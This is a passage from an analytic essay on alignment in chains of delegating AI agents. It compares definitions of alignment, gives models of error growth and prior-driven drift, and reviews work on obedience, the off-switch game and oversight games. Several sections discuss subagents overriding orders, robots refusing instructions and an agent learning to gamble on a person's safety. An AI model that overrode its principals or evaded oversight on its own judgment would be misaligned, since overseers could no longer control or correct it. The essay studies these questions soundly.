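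Jill should choose the safe drug even though she knows it isn't the best of the three, because one of the others is certainly better. She should therefore knowingly choose something that the objective standard rules out. This is different from bad luck, where she would do her best and happen to miss the right answer.

An intermediary could easily face the same choice. Suppose A remembers that H loves either strawberries or kiwis and is dangerously allergic to the other, but not which is which. A can't reach H, but knows that H quite likes apples. H in fact most wants strawberries. If A sets out to get apples, it isn't aligned under the actual-want definition, and it knows this before it leaves. If A instead tosses a coin to choose between strawberries and kiwis, and sets out to get strawberries, the definition counts it as aligned.

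If a developer trained A with a score based only on whether its aim matched H's want, apples would score zero every time and the coin toss would get full marks half the time, so A would learn to gamble with H's life. A score that also counted the harm of a wrong guess would avoid this, but the definition on its own doesn't account for that harm.

Fred Feldman rejects Jackson's verdict, insisting that in a case with the same structure the right treatment is the one that would actually be best. Mason agrees that an example alone doesn't refute Feldman. Jackson also argues that a guide to action "must in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind". Mason doubts that this helps, because what a reasonable person would do isn't necessarily a guide for someone less reasonable.

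We can be as ignorant about the best bet as about the best outcome, as a case by Holly Smith shows. A doctor knows the worst that each of three treatments could do, but none of the probabilities. A colleague says that the treatment with the mildest worst case isn't the best bet. The doctor can then rule out that treatment, but still can't tell which of the other two is the best bet.

Mason still holds that rightness takes uncertainty into account, and ties it to what a reasonable agent would believe, because an agent's actual beliefs could be crazy. Mason also sees a use for the objective sense. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that choosing it would have been right, and do better next time. The actual-want definition is similarly useful for reviewing an errand afterwards, but much less useful for telling A what to do.

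A defender of the actual-want definition could reply that H really wants A to play it safe when it doesn't know, and would surely say so if asked. This is a good reply, but it changes the definition. H's want is now about how A should act *given what A knows*, so to tell whether A is aligned, we have to look at A's evidence.

The evidence-relative definition does this explicitly, and in the allergy case it requires apples. Agency law often applies a similar standard, based on what an agent could reasonably believe. But evidence-relative alignment isn't transitive. Suppose H writes "apples" by mistake, and A reasonably asks B to buy apples. B manages H's grocery account and can see two years of orange purchases. B's evidence suggests that A wants apples but H wants oranges, so if B buys apples, it is aligned with A but not with H.

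This can't happen if A and B have the same evidence about H. Write ev(X, Y) for what X's evidence supports about Y's wants, and suppose again that A wants from B the very thing it is aiming at and that B's evidence about A is accurate. Then

aim(B) = ev(B, A) = want(A) = aim(A) = ev(A, H) = ev(B, H),

and B is aligned with H. So an intermediary can restore transitivity by passing on everything it knows about H, as long as B has no other sources. If all that evidence is misleading, H still gets apples. But the evidence-relative definition does rule out the mistakes that come from carelessness.

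### Other definitions in use

Several definitions in the alignment literature depend on more than an agent's beliefs. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defines two of them. He calls an agent *impact aligned* if it "doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic", and *intent aligned* if "the optimal policy for its behavioral objective" would be impact aligned.

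Impact alignment concerns what an agent does, regardless of what it was trying to do. It also compares the agent directly with humans, so it doesn't cover whether B is aligned with A. Someone who thinks getting the wrong fruit is too trivial to call bad could still count B as impact aligned.

Hubinger's intent alignment is closer to Christiano's but not the same. A *behavioral objective* is, roughly, the goal we would infer from an agent's behaviour if we had perfect methods and unlimited data. Hubinger describes the optimal policy for that objective as how the agent would behave if it never made mistakes. With unlimited data on A, we would see it buy oranges whenever it learned that H wanted them. Its objective is therefore to get H what H wants, and if it made no mistakes it would bring oranges, so A is intent aligned.

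We can't tell B's objective from the original errand, because B would buy apples whether it aimed to do what A asks or to satisfy H. The data would have to include errands on which B *knows* that A is wrong about what H wants. If B still buys apples, its objective is to do what A asks, and even perfect pursuit of that objective leads to apples. If B switches to oranges, its objective is to satisfy H.

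Hubinger holds that intent alignment and *capability robustness* together give impact alignment. An agent is capability robust if it performs well on its own objective, even in unfamiliar conditions. A reviewer of the post considered a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and couldn't say in what sense this person lacked capability robustness. The same puzzle arises when A follows H's note and buys apples. If "performs well" means doing as well as the evidence allows, A performs well and still brings the wrong fruit. If it means succeeding, Hubinger's claim holds, but an agent can lack capability robustness without being incompetent in the ordinary sense.

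People have also disagreed about what to call the alternatives to intent alignment. In one online discussion, the person who raised the question distinguished four options: an AI might intend to do what the human wants, achieve what the human wants, intend to pursue the human's true goals, or achieve those goals. Another participant called achieving what the human wants *outcome alignment*, and thought the options about true goals were just the case where the human wants the AI to work out those goals and pursue them.

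None of the four quite matches the actual-want definition. An AI that "intends to do what the human wants" could be aiming at whatever the human turns out to want, or at the particular thing the human does want. In the fruit errand, A does only the first. But the distinction between someone's goals and what they want an agent to do is useful. One participant gave the example of an employer who wants their parents looked after but doesn't want an employee to do it.

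In an earlier research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano thought this was practically equivalent to his own definition, because doing what H wants is a beneficial goal. He didn't think anyone could be asking for an AI that never pursued a harmful subgoal, since that would take perfect knowledge of the world. Wei Dai thought the word "reliably" counted against the two definitions being equivalent. He argued that most people would say an assistant who correctly understands H and brings oranges pursues beneficial goals more reliably than one who brings apples.

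Dai seems right about ordinary usage, and Christiano about what one can demand of an agent. Reliability comes in degrees, as Dai also noted, so the phrase allows some honest mistakes without specifying how many. The agenda lists getting the system to help its programmers improve it as a separate challenge, because mistakes in the first version are inevitable.

### Having every agent serve H directly

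Transitivity matters only if each agent serves the one above it. We could instead require every agent in the chain to aim at what H wants, and to treat instructions from other agents as information about what that is. B would then read "buy apples" as A's opinion that H wants apples. Alignment would not have to pass from A to B, because B would be aligned with H directly.

Tying the definition to what H actually wants has attractions. Brown and colleagues looked for a single test that would work on any robot, so in principle H could give B the same test as A. B may also know things that A doesn't. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* includes a worked example, which we restate here in terms of fruit. A thinks H is equally likely to want apples or oranges. The right fruit is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth -1, so if A chooses, it can expect 0. B has better evidence.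 It will be 80% sure if H wants apples and 90% sure if H wants oranges. B picks the right fruit in both cases, so if A leaves the choice to B, it can expect 1.

One drawback is that agents may guess differently about what H wants. Suppose H asks for a week in Portugal, and five subagents book the flights, hotel, car, restaurants and museum tickets. Each guesses separately whether H would prefer Lisbon or Porto, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right on only 59% of trips. Some of the other trips combine a flight to Lisbon with a hotel in Porto. If A had guessed once, with the same accuracy, and told all five subagents, they would all have been right on 90% of trips, and on the rest their bookings would at least have been for the same city. The subagents could agree on a city among themselves, but then most of them would again be acting on another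 agent's guess about H.

The other drawback is that subagents will override their instructions. As before, this hurts H whenever A is the better judge. It also makes planning harder for A, since A can't count on getting the parts it asked for.

In a large system, B may not know whom it ultimately serves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* predicts that in more autonomous economies of agents, some will act for other agents whose objectives are unknown. An agent several handovers down the chain might have to guess who H is before it can guess what H wants.

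Serving H directly may also mean obeying A. Like the employer with elderly parents, H may have goals that they don't want every agent to act on. If H put A in charge of the holiday, H probably wants the subagents to do what A tells them, at least most of the time. A subagent that books the Porto hotel on A's orders is then doing what H wants *it* to do, even if H would rather be in Lisbon.

The table applies each definition to the fruit errand. H wants oranges, A believes H wants apples, and B buys apples because A asked for them. B knows that A is shopping for somebody and assumes, based only on A's order, that this person wants apples.

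| Definition | Is B aligned with A? | Is B aligned with H? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief-relative | Yes | Yes, because B believes H wants apples |
| Evidence-relative | Yes | Yes, because the order is B's only evidence |
| Actual-want | Yes | No |
| Outcome alignment | Yes | No |
| Hubinger's impact alignment | Doesn't apply | Only if the wrong fruit doesn't count as bad |
| Hubinger's intent alignment | Doesn't apply | Only if B would switch to oranges on learning that H wants them |
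| MIRI's "reliably pursues beneficial goals" | Doesn't apply | Depends on how many honest mistakes "reliably" allows |

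## Models of how errors grow, cancel or settle along a chain

A definition of alignment determines which agents count as aligned, but not how often H gets the wrong fruit after ten handovers. Predicting that requires an assumption about how each agent's mistakes combine with those it inherits, and different assumptions give very different answers.

### When one mistake ruins the task

In the simplest model, each step goes right with probability 0.95 and nobody undoes a mistake. The chance that every step goes right is then 0.95 raised to the number of steps, which is about 0.60 after ten steps and 0.08 after fifty. The economist Oliver Williamson used the same kind of multiplication to model how orders weaken as they pass down a firm's hierarchy.

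A common objection is that this treats errors as independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of AI agents that work out value-added tax, notes that errors in such systems are rarely independent. A wrong early classification can bias later reasoning about jurisdiction, rates and exemptions.

That kind of dependence doesn't change the 0.60. The multiplication only requires that each step goes right 95% of the time *when every earlier step went right*. Once one step has gone wrong, the task has failed, so further mistakes don't affect the total.

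Dependence between errors does matter if some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of all requests are clear and agents never misread them, but on the vague half they get each step right only 90% of the time. The average per step is still 95%. Over ten steps, the chain succeeds on all the clear requests and 35% of the vague ones, or 67% overall. The simple model, which applies the 95% average to every request, predicts 60%, which is too low overall and much too high for vague requests.

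The chance of error can also change with the length of the task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares a single agent, whose error rate rises as its record of the work gets longer, with a chain of agents that each start fresh but lose something at every handover. In its illustrative example, agents reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, but if it works alone, its failure rate rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Each handover cuts the chance of success by about 2%.

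If a new agent takes over after every transaction, then by these figures the chain has a 75% chance of getting a ten-transaction ledger right, compared with 84% for the single agent. At 22 transactions, the chain becomes more likely than the single agent to get the ledger right. At fifty, the chain has a 22% chance and the single agent less than 6%.

Anchan and Sen then tried a real ledger task with one language model. They measured the decline with length and the loss at handovers in separate runs, and predicted that a chain of agents doing five steps each would start to win at ten steps. It won at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. This is decent support for multiplying success rates, although they never tested a length near the predicted crossover. The ledger task also lets an agent check an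 entry against the transaction, while a subagent often has nothing of H's to check an order against.

Very long chains can work if each step is reliable enough. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, in which AI agents solved a puzzle of a million steps without an error. At each step, the system collected answers until one was ahead by a fixed number of votes. If each vote is independently right 95% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, requiring a lead of six votes would let through about one error in 47 million steps. But voting only corrects errors that the voters make separately, so it won't help if A's note wrongly says "apples" and every subagent relies on it.

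### When a second mistake can undo the first

If there are only two options, a second misreading restores the original. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, write the chance of being right as (1 + μ)/2, so that μ is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for certainty. A message that gets reversed 5% of the time multiplies μ by 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. After ten handovers the chance of being right is therefore

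(1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2 ≈ 0.67.

The same formula gave the 82% in the earlier errand. The table extends that comparison of two and eleven kinds of fruit to longer chains. It assumes that each step goes wrong 5% of the time and that all wrong options are equally likely.

| Steps | No mistake ever undone | Two kinds of fruit | Eleven kinds of fruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
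| 50 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

With eleven kinds of fruit, H is hardly better off after ten steps than if no mistake were ever undone. In the long run, H does no better than someone who picks a fruit at random.

H can do worse than that if agents make one mistake more often than its opposite. Suppose they misread "oranges" as "apples" 10% of the time, but "apples" as "oranges" only 2%. If H wants oranges, the chance of getting them falls to 40% after ten steps and eventually to 2/(2 + 10), or one in six.

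### When errors have a size

Some mistakes are a matter of degree. Suppose H wants to spend €1,000 on a hotel, and we measure errors as a fraction of that amount, so misjudging it by €100 is an error of 0.1. If ten agents in a row each add €100 because they all think H would like somewhere nicer, the errors add up to 1.0 and H pays double. As in the worst case of the tolerance example, all the errors are in the same direction.

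If each agent is instead as likely to go €100 too low as €100 too high, and the errors are independent, many of them cancel. The typical total error then grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, after ten steps. Liu and colleagues get the same growth for a chain that passes on an estimate without adding new evidence.

Real agents probably have both independent errors and a shared bias. Suppose each agent adds an independent error of 0.1 and a shared bias of 0.02. After 10 steps, the bias adds up to 0.2 and the independent errors to about 0.32. After 25 steps, each totals 0.5. After 100 steps, the bias has reached 2.0 and the independent errors 1.0. So a bias too small to notice in a test with two agents can dominate a long chain.

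*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that errors in long delegated workflows were sparse but severe, so the assumption of many small errors may also be wrong for language models.

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, model an agent that makes T tool calls in a row. They score each response from 0 to 1 for how far it departs from the facts it should contain. They prove that the total of these scores stays within order √T of its expected value, which grows at most in proportion to T. They say this rules out exponential growth in error.

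A sum of T scores between 0 and 1 can never exceed T, so the useful part of the theorem is its limit on how far the total strays from its average. This result assumes that each response has less and less influence on later ones. In one version of the model, if the influence halves at every step, a single response can change the expected total by at most 3. If the influence shrinks by only a tenth at every step, the limit is 11. But an inherited error may not fade, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Once A has asked for apples, for example, the tenth agent can be just as wrong as the second.

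Now suppose each agent removes part of the error it inherits. If a share c survives and the agent adds a new error ε, then

next error = c × last error + ε.

Suppose each agent multiplies the error it inherits by c and adds a new error ε = 0.1. With c = 0.5, the error goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and settles at ε/(1 − c) = 0.2, so the length of the chain hardly matters. With c = 0.9, the error is 0.65 after ten steps and settles at 1.0. With c = 1, agents remove none of the inherited error, and the errors add up. If agents exaggerate the error they inherit, so that c = 1.2, it reaches 2.6 after ten steps and almost 19 after twenty.

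The value of c depends on what makes an agent question what it is told. The equation also relies on an unstated assumption about what the agents correct *towards*. Suppose most people spend €500 on a hotel, and each agent moves the figure it receives halfway towards €500 because €1,000 looks like a lot. The figure goes from €1,000 to €750, €625 and €563, and settles at €500. Each correction looks sensible and halves the distance from €500, but it moves the figure further from what H wants.

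Averaging several reports can also reduce errors. Liu and colleagues analyse trees of agents in which each agent averages the messages of b others and passes the result up. Averaging cancels some of the error, but each message adds new noise, so the squared error settles at

σ²/((b − 1)(1 − ρ)),

where σ is the typical size of the noise and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. With three reports to average, noise of 0.1 and no correlation, the typical error settles at about 0.07. If the correlation is 0.9, as it might be for copies of one model, the error settles at about 0.22. The agents at the bottom of the tree each need their own estimate of the right answer. In a delegation chain, that would mean many agents who had each learned about H separately.

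### What a message can carry

An agent can't reliably correct towards H's wants without some information about them. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, limits how much it can have. Let W be what H wants, M the message that A sends, and N whatever B works out or passes on. If B learns about H only from M, then

I(W; N) ≤ I(W; M),

where I is the *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Whatever B does, N can't reveal more about H's wants than A's message did.

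Suppose H is equally likely to want oranges, lemons, apples or pears, so it takes two bits to specify the fruit. A knows that H wants oranges but asks for "citrus fruit", which carries only one bit. However long B thinks, it will be right half the time, even though nobody made a mistake. In the chain with two equally likely fruits and a 5% chance of reversal at each handover, the message carries 0.71 bits after one handover and 0.09 after ten.

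Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to language models. In their proof, anyone who has all of A's information could write A's message and then do exactly what B would do with it. The best use of A's information is therefore at least as good as the best use of the message.

This comparison assumes the best possible use of the context. A real agent may use a long and messy context badly, and Tran and Kiela point out that a well-designed group of agents might then do better. In their tests on multi-step reasoning questions, with equal thinking budgets, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest.

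The inequality is about information, but an agent can become more accurate without gaining any. If A mistypes and asks for 500 apples for H's fruit salad, B will guess that H wants 5. B has no new evidence about H, but its knowledge of fruit salads lets it make better use of the message.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides a planner's risk of error into the lowest risk possible with the information it has and the excess risk from using that information badly. Going over the same information again can reduce only the excess. To reduce the minimum, the planner needs another source of information.

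Asking one question may not be enough to find out what H wants. In one model, several options are equally likely and the planner can ask about one at a time. With h options and q questions, its chance of success is at most (q + 1)/h. If A's message leaves four fruits equally likely and B can ask H about only one of them, B will choose the right fruit at most half the time.

A short message can help by pointing to a better source. Ao and colleagues show that two reports of the same length and accuracy can leave the planner with very different amounts of work, because one may answer the question immediately while the other shows where to look. For example, A could write "buy apples" or "H's list is on the fridge". The second message doesn't mention apples, but it lets B read the list itself instead of depending on A's reading of H. Fan and colleagues likewise suggest returning to authoritative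 data about every nine steps, which was enough to control errors in their experiments with three small language models.

### How a shared prior takes over

When a message leaves something open, an agent falls back on its *prior*, what it believed before the message. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) shows how this affects a long chain. The paper is about people who learn a language from earlier learners, but its mathematics is general.

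The first learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced it, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data for the next learner, who does the same. Each learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its updated probabilities. As the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner picks a given hypothesis converges to the hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

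Suppose every agent starts out thinking that a person wants apples with probability 0.8 and oranges with probability 0.2. Each message, including H's own, names the intended fruit 90% of the time and the other fruit 10% of the time. H wants oranges. An agent that hears "oranges" gives them a probability of

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69,

and one that hears "apples" gives oranges only 0.03. Averaging over the messages they might hear, the first agent picks oranges 63% of the time, the second 43%, the third 32% and the tenth 20%. The tenth agent picks oranges about as often as it would if H had never said anything.

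This happens because H's message enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every step. The gap between the agents' choices and the prior shrinks by a constant factor at each step, about 0.53 here. Adding more possibilities may not slow this shrinking much. According to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), in a simple model of language evolution, the number of rounds before a chain stops learning anything new grows only a little faster than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

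The proof requires all the learners to have the same prior and the same ways of learning and producing data. Each must learn from a single predecessor and pick a hypothesis at random according to its updated probabilities. There must also be some chance of getting from any hypothesis to any other. This last condition fails if agents never misread "oranges", because the chain then passes it on forever without drift.

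The result changes if agents always pick the most likely hypothesis. In the example, they would believe every message, because even "oranges" is strong enough evidence to outweigh the prior for apples. The chance of oranges would then fall towards one half. If their prior for apples were 0.95, they would pick apples whatever the message said, and H's wish would be lost at the first step.

Copies of one model come unusually close to having the same prior and the same ways of reading and writing, and a subagent that sees only its prompt has a single source. It is less clear whether the copies choose their answers at random in the required way. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) develops a method for telling whether a language model samples its answers this way or chooses them deterministically.

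*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that language models aren't ideal Bayesians either. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites research that found similar dynamics in learners that aren't Bayesian, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction was enough to produce them. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports that loops of image and text generators drift towards stock images, which is a similar effect.

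A chain of current models would presumably pass on "buy oranges" correctly. Drift is more likely to affect things messages leave vague, such as how much risk H is willing to take with their savings, and to move towards the model's prior about what people usually want. People with ordinary wants might never notice. If the prior in the example matches the population, a long chain brings apples to 80% of the people who want apples, but oranges to only 20% of those who want oranges. A model that serves millions of people would push all of them in the same direction, and this kind of error matters most for the debate about human influence.

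Giving each agent its own evidence changes where the chain ends up. Perfors and Navarro (2011) showed in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* that if learners also see events that bear on which language is likely, the chain settles roughly on what the prior and the events together support. They tested this with chains of 20 people who learned words for squares of different sizes and shades. The final words mostly sorted the squares by size when the sizes fell into two clusters, and by shade when the shades did. Each condition had only two chains, but the difference was large.

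In the fruit example, suppose we show H's old shopping list to every agent, and the list alone would raise an agent's probability for oranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Since all the agents have the list, it works like a new shared prior, and the chain now settles at 80% oranges.

### Trusting an agent that trusts another

Before handing over a task, a principal has to judge what the agent will do with it. If everyone has the same values, one strong kind of trust does carry down a chain. *Total trust*, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* found necessary for delegating every decision, has an exact definition. H totally trusts A if, for any quantity X and any threshold t,

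E_H[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Here E_H and E_A are H's and A's expectations. So if H learned that A expects a hotel to be worth at least €500 to H, H would also expect it to be worth at least €500.

The paper's Theorem 3.2, which comes from work by Dorst and colleagues, assumes that H and A have the same values and face the same decisions. It states that H totally trusts A if and only if, for every possible decision, H expects A's choice to be at least as good as any option H could pick now.

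In the earlier example, B knows more than A about H's taste in fruit. B's probability for apples will be 0.8 if H wants apples and 0.1 if H wants oranges. A totally trusts B because B favours the correct fruit in both cases and A's own probability of 0.5 lies between B's two.

Suppose A were already 90% sure that H wants apples, and B could take a bet that costs 0.15 and pays 1 if H wants oranges. B would take the bet in either case, because it never puts the probability of oranges below 0.2. A puts it at only 0.1, so A would expect to lose 0.05 by letting B decide.

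H must see near-perfect alignment in A when their values may differ, according to the paper's Theorem 3.4. The theorem assumes that agents are certain of their own beliefs and values and that the set of possible acts is suitably rich. It doesn't cover B in the fruit example, because B isn't certain of its own beliefs. When B is 80% sure of apples, it gives a 20% probability to a case in which it would be 90% sure of oranges.

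H needs much less for a narrow set of decisions. In another of the paper's examples, H thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and can let A decide whether to take a bet on it. A's estimate will be either 60% or 40%. H thinks A is far too cautious, and would be certain of rain after learning that A's estimate was 60%, or certain of no rain after learning that it was 40%. H loses nothing by letting A decide, whatever the bet costs. But if the bet costs 0.9 and pays 1, A will turn it down even when its estimate is 60%, though H would want to take the bet if H knew that estimate.

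We can now show that total trust composes. Suppose H, A and B have the same values, H totally trusts A, and H is certain that A totally trusts B. Take any decision. Let S be the payoff from letting B choose, and let O be the payoff from any one of the options. By Theorem 3.2, A expects S to be at least as good as O, so E_A(S − O) ≥ 0. H is already certain of this, so learning it would not change H's expectations. Applying H's total trust in A, with X = S − O and t = 0, gives

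E_H[S − O] = E_H[S − O | E_A(S − O) ≥ 0] ≥ 0.

H therefore expects B's choice to be at least as good as any option. This holds for every decision, so by Theorem 3.2 H totally trusts B. The same argument extends to longer chains, as long as H is certain that each agent totally trusts the next.

The proof requires H to be certain that A trusts B. If H thinks there is a 1% chance that A doesn't, and H would lose 1,000 by letting B choose in that case, the expected loss is 10, which may outweigh what H expects to gain the rest of the time. The proof also assumes that B makes the decision, which isn't true if an intermediary has already decided and tells B to buy apples.

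Most importantly, the proof guarantees only what H expects to happen. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) connects total trust with how accurate one expects another's estimates to be, and those expectations can be wrong. Suppose B has mixed up two customers' files. B is 80% sure that H wants apples when H wants oranges, and 90% sure that H wants oranges when H wants apples. Neither H nor A knows this, so A still totally trusts B. If the right fruit has a payoff of 1 and the wrong one −1, A expects 1 on every errand and H gets −1.

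## When a subagent should question its instructions

One question to H would have revealed the mixed-up files. But people don't want to delegate to an agent that questions every order. B must decide under uncertainty whether to follow an order, override it or ask about it, and in simple cases we can calculate the best choice.

### Orders as evidence

Suppose the shop sells only apples and oranges, and A's request matches what H wants 80% of the time, whichever fruit that is. B wants H to have the right fruit, so it treats A's request as evidence about what H wants. If B has no other information, it starts at even odds. When A asks for apples, B's probability that H wants oranges falls to 0.2, and B buys apples. A subagent that cared only about what A believes would also buy apples.

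Now suppose B has seen an old shopping list, which put its probability for oranges at 0.7 before A's order arrived. By Bayes' rule, the order lowers it to

(0.7 × 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.

B still buys apples, but it has a 37% chance of being wrong. If H would give a reliable answer, B should ask whenever the loss from asking is less than 37% of the loss from a wrong purchase. If B's prior for oranges were 0.9, its probability for oranges would still be 0.69 after the order. B would then buy oranges, while the subagent that serves A's beliefs would buy apples.

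| B's prior for oranges | After A asks for apples | B buys | Most B should pay to ask, as a share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | apples | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | apples | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | either | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | oranges | 0.31 |

So redefining alignment in terms of what H wants changes what B does only if B has evidence of its own or can ask. Even then, B needs strong evidence to override A. With two fruits and equal losses, it should do so only if its prior probability that H wants the fruit A didn't order is higher than A's accuracy.

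Unequal losses move this threshold. If bringing apples to someone who wants oranges is three times as bad as the reverse, B should buy oranges even when their probability is 37%. The length of the chain matters too. Suppose H's wish passes through two intermediaries, and each swaps the fruits 20% of the time. The order that reaches B then matches H's wish on only 68% of errands. If B's prior for oranges is 70% and the order is for apples, B should put the probability of oranges at 52% and override the order.

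The calculation assumes that A's mistakes are independent of B's evidence. If A read the same shopping list and asked for apples anyway, its order already takes the list into account, and B shouldn't count the list twice. If A has seen everything B has and reasons well, B should adopt A's probabilities, which philosophers call *reflecting* an expert. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* cites results showing that, under standard conditions, an agent reflects an expert exactly when it is willing to let the expert decide.

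A can help by telling B how sure it is. Suppose A has evidence that B hasn't seen, and this evidence alone makes apples 60% likely. If B's prior for oranges is 70%, combining it with A's evidence gives oranges a probability of 61%, so B should buy oranges. If A's evidence makes apples 99% likely, the probability of oranges drops to 2%, and B should follow the order.

### Where the idea comes from

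Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed this approach in a series of mathematical models. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human who knows a reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both receive the human's reward, so the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants. It doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If people want coffee in the morning, the robot should want them to have coffee without wanting any itself.

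The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paper clip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, the human would make two paper clips. The robot might then conclude that paper clips matter much more and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, their two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot can tell that the human values both kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, an intermediary that knows its subagent will interpret an order should word the order with that interpretation in mind.

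But this game has no intermediary. When A instructs B, neither of them knows H's reward function. The researchers prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state of the world and its belief about the reward. Their proof relies on the reward being the human's only private information. A may remember a conversation with H that B never saw, so the result doesn't automatically apply to A and B.

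*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to goals that a designer writes down. Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so a robot that takes her goal literally may drive through it. The robot in the paper instead reasons that Alice chose a goal that works in the places she had in mind, none of which had lava. A goal that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't tell whether she wants it to avoid lava. In simulated grid worlds, a robot that reasoned this way and planned cautiously went around the lava.

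The model makes a written goal more probable the better it works, by the designer's true standards, in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(written goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in that environment).

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing goals.

This gives B a reason to question some orders even if it knows nothing about H. Suppose A asks for "the cheapest fruit", expecting the shop to sell apples and oranges, and B finds half-rotten pears at half the price. Someone who hated rotten fruit could have given the same order with the same expectation, so B should ask or leave the pears alone. But B has no such reason to question the order if A knew exactly what the shop sold and was wrong about H's taste.

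### When the subagent's model of the person is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can refuse orders. The robot learns about a human's preferences from the human's orders, which are usually good but include random mistakes. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the human is correct, the best robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one. The best robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes.

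A wrong model can reverse this advantage. In the fruit example, if B has a prior of 0.9 for oranges, it buys oranges whatever A says. If 90% of people in H's position want oranges, B is right 90% of the time and an obedient subagent is right 80% of the time. But if only half of them want oranges, B is right half the time, while the obedient subagent is still right 80%.

Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. When the robot's model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. The robot disobeyed too often when its model left out some of the ten features, and could then do worse than one that always obeyed. For instance, A might keep telling B to buy apples because H needs fruit that will last until Friday. If B thinks only taste and price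 matter to H, these instructions will look like mistakes.

The paper suggests a safeguard for a robot that uses whichever estimate best fits the orders, without any prior. If its model of the human is adequate, such a robot should almost always agree with the first order it receives. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and checks how often it would have agreed with each order if it had seen only that one. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. Unlike the theoretically best robot, this kind also behaves the same if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

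The model's assumption that mistakes are random becomes a serious problem if we replace the human with an intermediary, A. Random mistakes average out over many orders, but if A firmly believes that H likes apples, it will ask for apples every time. After a hundred orders, B will be confident that H likes apples, although it has learned only what A believes.

### What a question is worth

More recent models are much larger and more practical, but most still involve one person and one AI. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the game to around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and notes that earlier studies typically allowed about ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both the human and the assistant to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated games. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what the robot learns from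 an action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. B therefore needs some idea of what A would have written if H had wanted oranges.

Another line of work starts from the *off-switch game*, in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. A robot that is unsure of its goal can benefit from leaving the decision to the person, who may know better. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends this to a repeated choice between acting alone and asking. The AI learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when doing so is safe.

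*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language-model agents weigh the expected benefit of asking the user a question against the effort it requires from the user. Being 80% sure may be enough for buying fruit but not for a medical diagnosis, and a fixed confidence threshold ignores that difference in stakes.

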